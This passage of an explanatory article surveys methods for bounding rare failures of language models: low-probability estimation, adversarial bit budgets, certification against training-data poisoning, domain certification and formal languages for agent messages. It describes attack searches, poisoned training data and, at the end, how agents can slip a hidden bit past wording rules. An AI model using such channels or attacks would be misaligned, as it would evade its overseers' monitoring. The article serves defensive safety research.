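A weaker kind of guarantee limits how often a failure happens instead of ruling it out. Zhou and colleagues certify questions in this sense when a model withstands at least 90% of random perturbations. ARC is interested in much rarer failures. Wu and Hilton define low probability estimation as the task of estimating

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for inputs x drawn from a distribution D

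where M is the model and C is a test that returns 1 for an unwanted output, when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Such failures matter even without an attacker. A system that answers a billion prompts a day will produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day.

Wu and Hilton compared methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal digits or English words, and the rare event was that a particular token got the highest score. They found the true probabilities, which lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5, by running each model on 2^32 (4.3 billion) inputs. Each method was then used to estimate them from only 2^16 (65,536) runs.

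Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the event common, then reweight them to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. The simpler method chooses each token independently, multiplying its usual probability by e^(s/T), where s is a gradient estimate of the token's effect and T is adjustable. Boix-Adsera and Tessler used the same kind of formula to tilt their random prompts towards the extremes, with fitted effects instead of gradients. The second method takes a random walk through whole inputs, with steps adapted from GCG, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

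The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models are harder to approximate as linear and depend more on interactions between tokens. Three tiny models are weak evidence for a trend. The simpler method also relies on accurate gradients, and gradients can be inaccurate even when effects add.

Both methods fail if they never find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations. Their main method of this type, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts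 and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In their tests, it did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) ranked the estimation methods differently on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had removed these zeros by adjusting the estimates to fit the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead scored the raw estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero.

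Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activation vectors, discards those on which the target token is furthest from being the model's top prediction, copies the rest, moves the copies at random and repeats. If each round keeps half the vectors, thirty rounds correspond to a probability of 2^−30, or about one in a billion. This method was generally the most accurate when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates tended to be too high.

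For a safety guarantee, overestimating is better than underestimating, but a method that only tends to overestimate does not provide an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu's method draws its vectors from a formula fitted to ordinary activations, and they traced some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails. All these tests also drew tokens independently and considered only a single output token, so they are very different from a conversation with a chatbot.

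The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to replace sampling with calculations from the weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate distribution through a simple feed-forward network, layer by layer, without running the network on any input. With about as much computation as N samples would take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. But it works only for wide networks with random weights. Training introduces structure that the approximation doesn't track, and ARC is still looking for a way to include it.

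### Why a chosen prompt escapes an average

Even if one of these methods proved that only one in a billion versions of the walking story changes the answer, someone who found one of those versions could change the answer every time they used it.

The budget in bits makes the gap precise. If an adversary's way of choosing prompts makes no prompt more than 2^b times as likely as it is under D, then

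P(failure under the adversary) ≤ 2^b · P(failure under D)

| Choice available to the adversary | b (bits) | Limit if P(failure under D) is 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 random versions | 10 | about one in a million |
| Best of a billion random versions | 30 | none |
| Any one of the 10^20 versions | 66 | none |

A low enough average thus protects against someone who just keeps retrying, but not against someone who understands the structure of the effects. Such a person can use an additive model to find extreme prompts with far fewer tests than random search needs, so limiting the number of queries doesn't limit the bits of choice to the same extent. To exclude every version of the story, the probability under D would have to be below 10^−20. Since each version has a probability of exactly 10^−20, that means it would have to be zero, which would make the estimate a certificate.

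The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes changing D by treating a red team, the people or programs that search for harmful inputs, as a random process that produces prompts. We can then ask how likely this process is to succeed, even if it never has. In the walking story, D could be the tilted distribution that favours wordings with aligned effects. A low failure probability under that distribution would be much more reassuring than a low one under random wording. However, it would cover only attackers whose prompts resemble those of the modelled process, and a new search method could produce prompts that the process almost never generates.

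Another source of randomness is the model's sampling of its output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same query repeatedly. This avoids the question of who chose the prompt, but the estimate applies only to that prompt.

### Which changes in the output matter

For a yes-or-no question, we want to prevent any change of answer. In longer answers, though, most changes of wording are as harmless as paraphrases in the prompt. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two properties that a certificate could cover. An answer is stable if no token changes, and valid if an attacker can't make the model produce a specified harmful text.

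They compare a reply that begins "You should clean the surface" and recommends bleach with water to one that begins "To sanitize the counter-top" and recommends bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. The change from "You" to "To" counts as a failure under a stability certificate, although the first word has nothing to do with the danger. A validity certificate can exclude that change and cover the words about ammonia.

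Their attacker changes the training data, not the prompt. Their defence divides the data into separate parts, trains one copy of the model on each and has the copies vote on every token, so a corrupted training example can affect only one copy's vote. Suppose that 12 of 20 copies vote for "You", 8 for "To" and none for "Sure". Two corrupted examples could produce a tie between "You" and "To", so the first token is certifiably stable against only one. Making "Sure" win would take at least seven corrupted examples, because it would have to overtake both "You" and "To".

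The results show a similar gap. For OLMo-1B, a small open model trained on human preferences, the average certified lengths were as follows.

| Corrupted examples | Tokens certified as unchanged | Tokens certified against a given harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 9.2 |

The two columns used slightly different sampling settings, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. In a test with 500 copies of a model that selects software tools, an attacker would need to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to force a different tool call in the median case. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Running them one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, but running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

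Ghitu and Wicker say that attacks through the prompt remain an open problem. Their distinction between validity and stability also applies to these attacks, and SmoothLLM's vote on whether a response is a jailbreak already targets something closer to validity than stability. Their proof about training data does not apply, because a reworded prompt reaches every copy of the model at once and could change every vote.

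Validity also raises the paraphrase problem for outputs. A certificate that a model won't write "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out the same advice in other words. Tool calls are much easier to certify because each action has only a few possible forms.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, define unwanted outputs more broadly. For a model with a narrow job, such as customer support, their method bounds the probability of answers outside the intended domain, even under adversarial prompts. The bound doesn't depend on measuring how far the prompt has changed, but it wouldn't help with the walking story, where "yes" and "no" are both legitimate answers.

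### Moving important messages into a formal language

Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest a way to avoid measuring changes in wording. They argue that if nobody finds a reliable way to detect or remove stacked cues, safety guarantees and messages between AI agents will have to use a formal or semi-formal language that leaves no room for such cues.

A structured format is not enough by itself. JSON has a strict grammar, yet in their own experiments irrelevant metadata in JSON changed several models' answers. The grammar fixed the punctuation but left twelve fields free to vary. To remove the cues, a language would need exactly one way of writing each message, with a fixed order of fields, no free text and no values that the receiver doesn't need.

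A developer could run the model on every message in a small enough language of this kind. Five fields with eight possible values each give 32,768 messages. If the rest of the prompt stayed the same and the model's output were deterministic, the results would be a certificate covering every message, with no need for a Lipschitz constant or an additive model. The developer would have to repeat the check after every change to the model or the surrounding instructions. Ten more such fields would make a full check infeasible.

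The main drawback of a formal language is how much it can't express. A payment request fits into a few fields, but a patient's description of a pain or an engineer's doubts about a design don't. Someone also has to translate ordinary language into the formal one. If a language model does this, stacked cues in the original text can cause a translation error, and the formal message will contain no trace of the wording that caused it. A person can check a translated payment request more easily than a long paraphrase, but checking every message would remove much of the benefit of automation.

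A formal language would also narrow the hidden channel between agents without closing it. An agent allowed to propose a meeting at 9:00 or 9:05 can still send one bit by choosing between them, and no rule about wording can prevent this as long as both times are valid.
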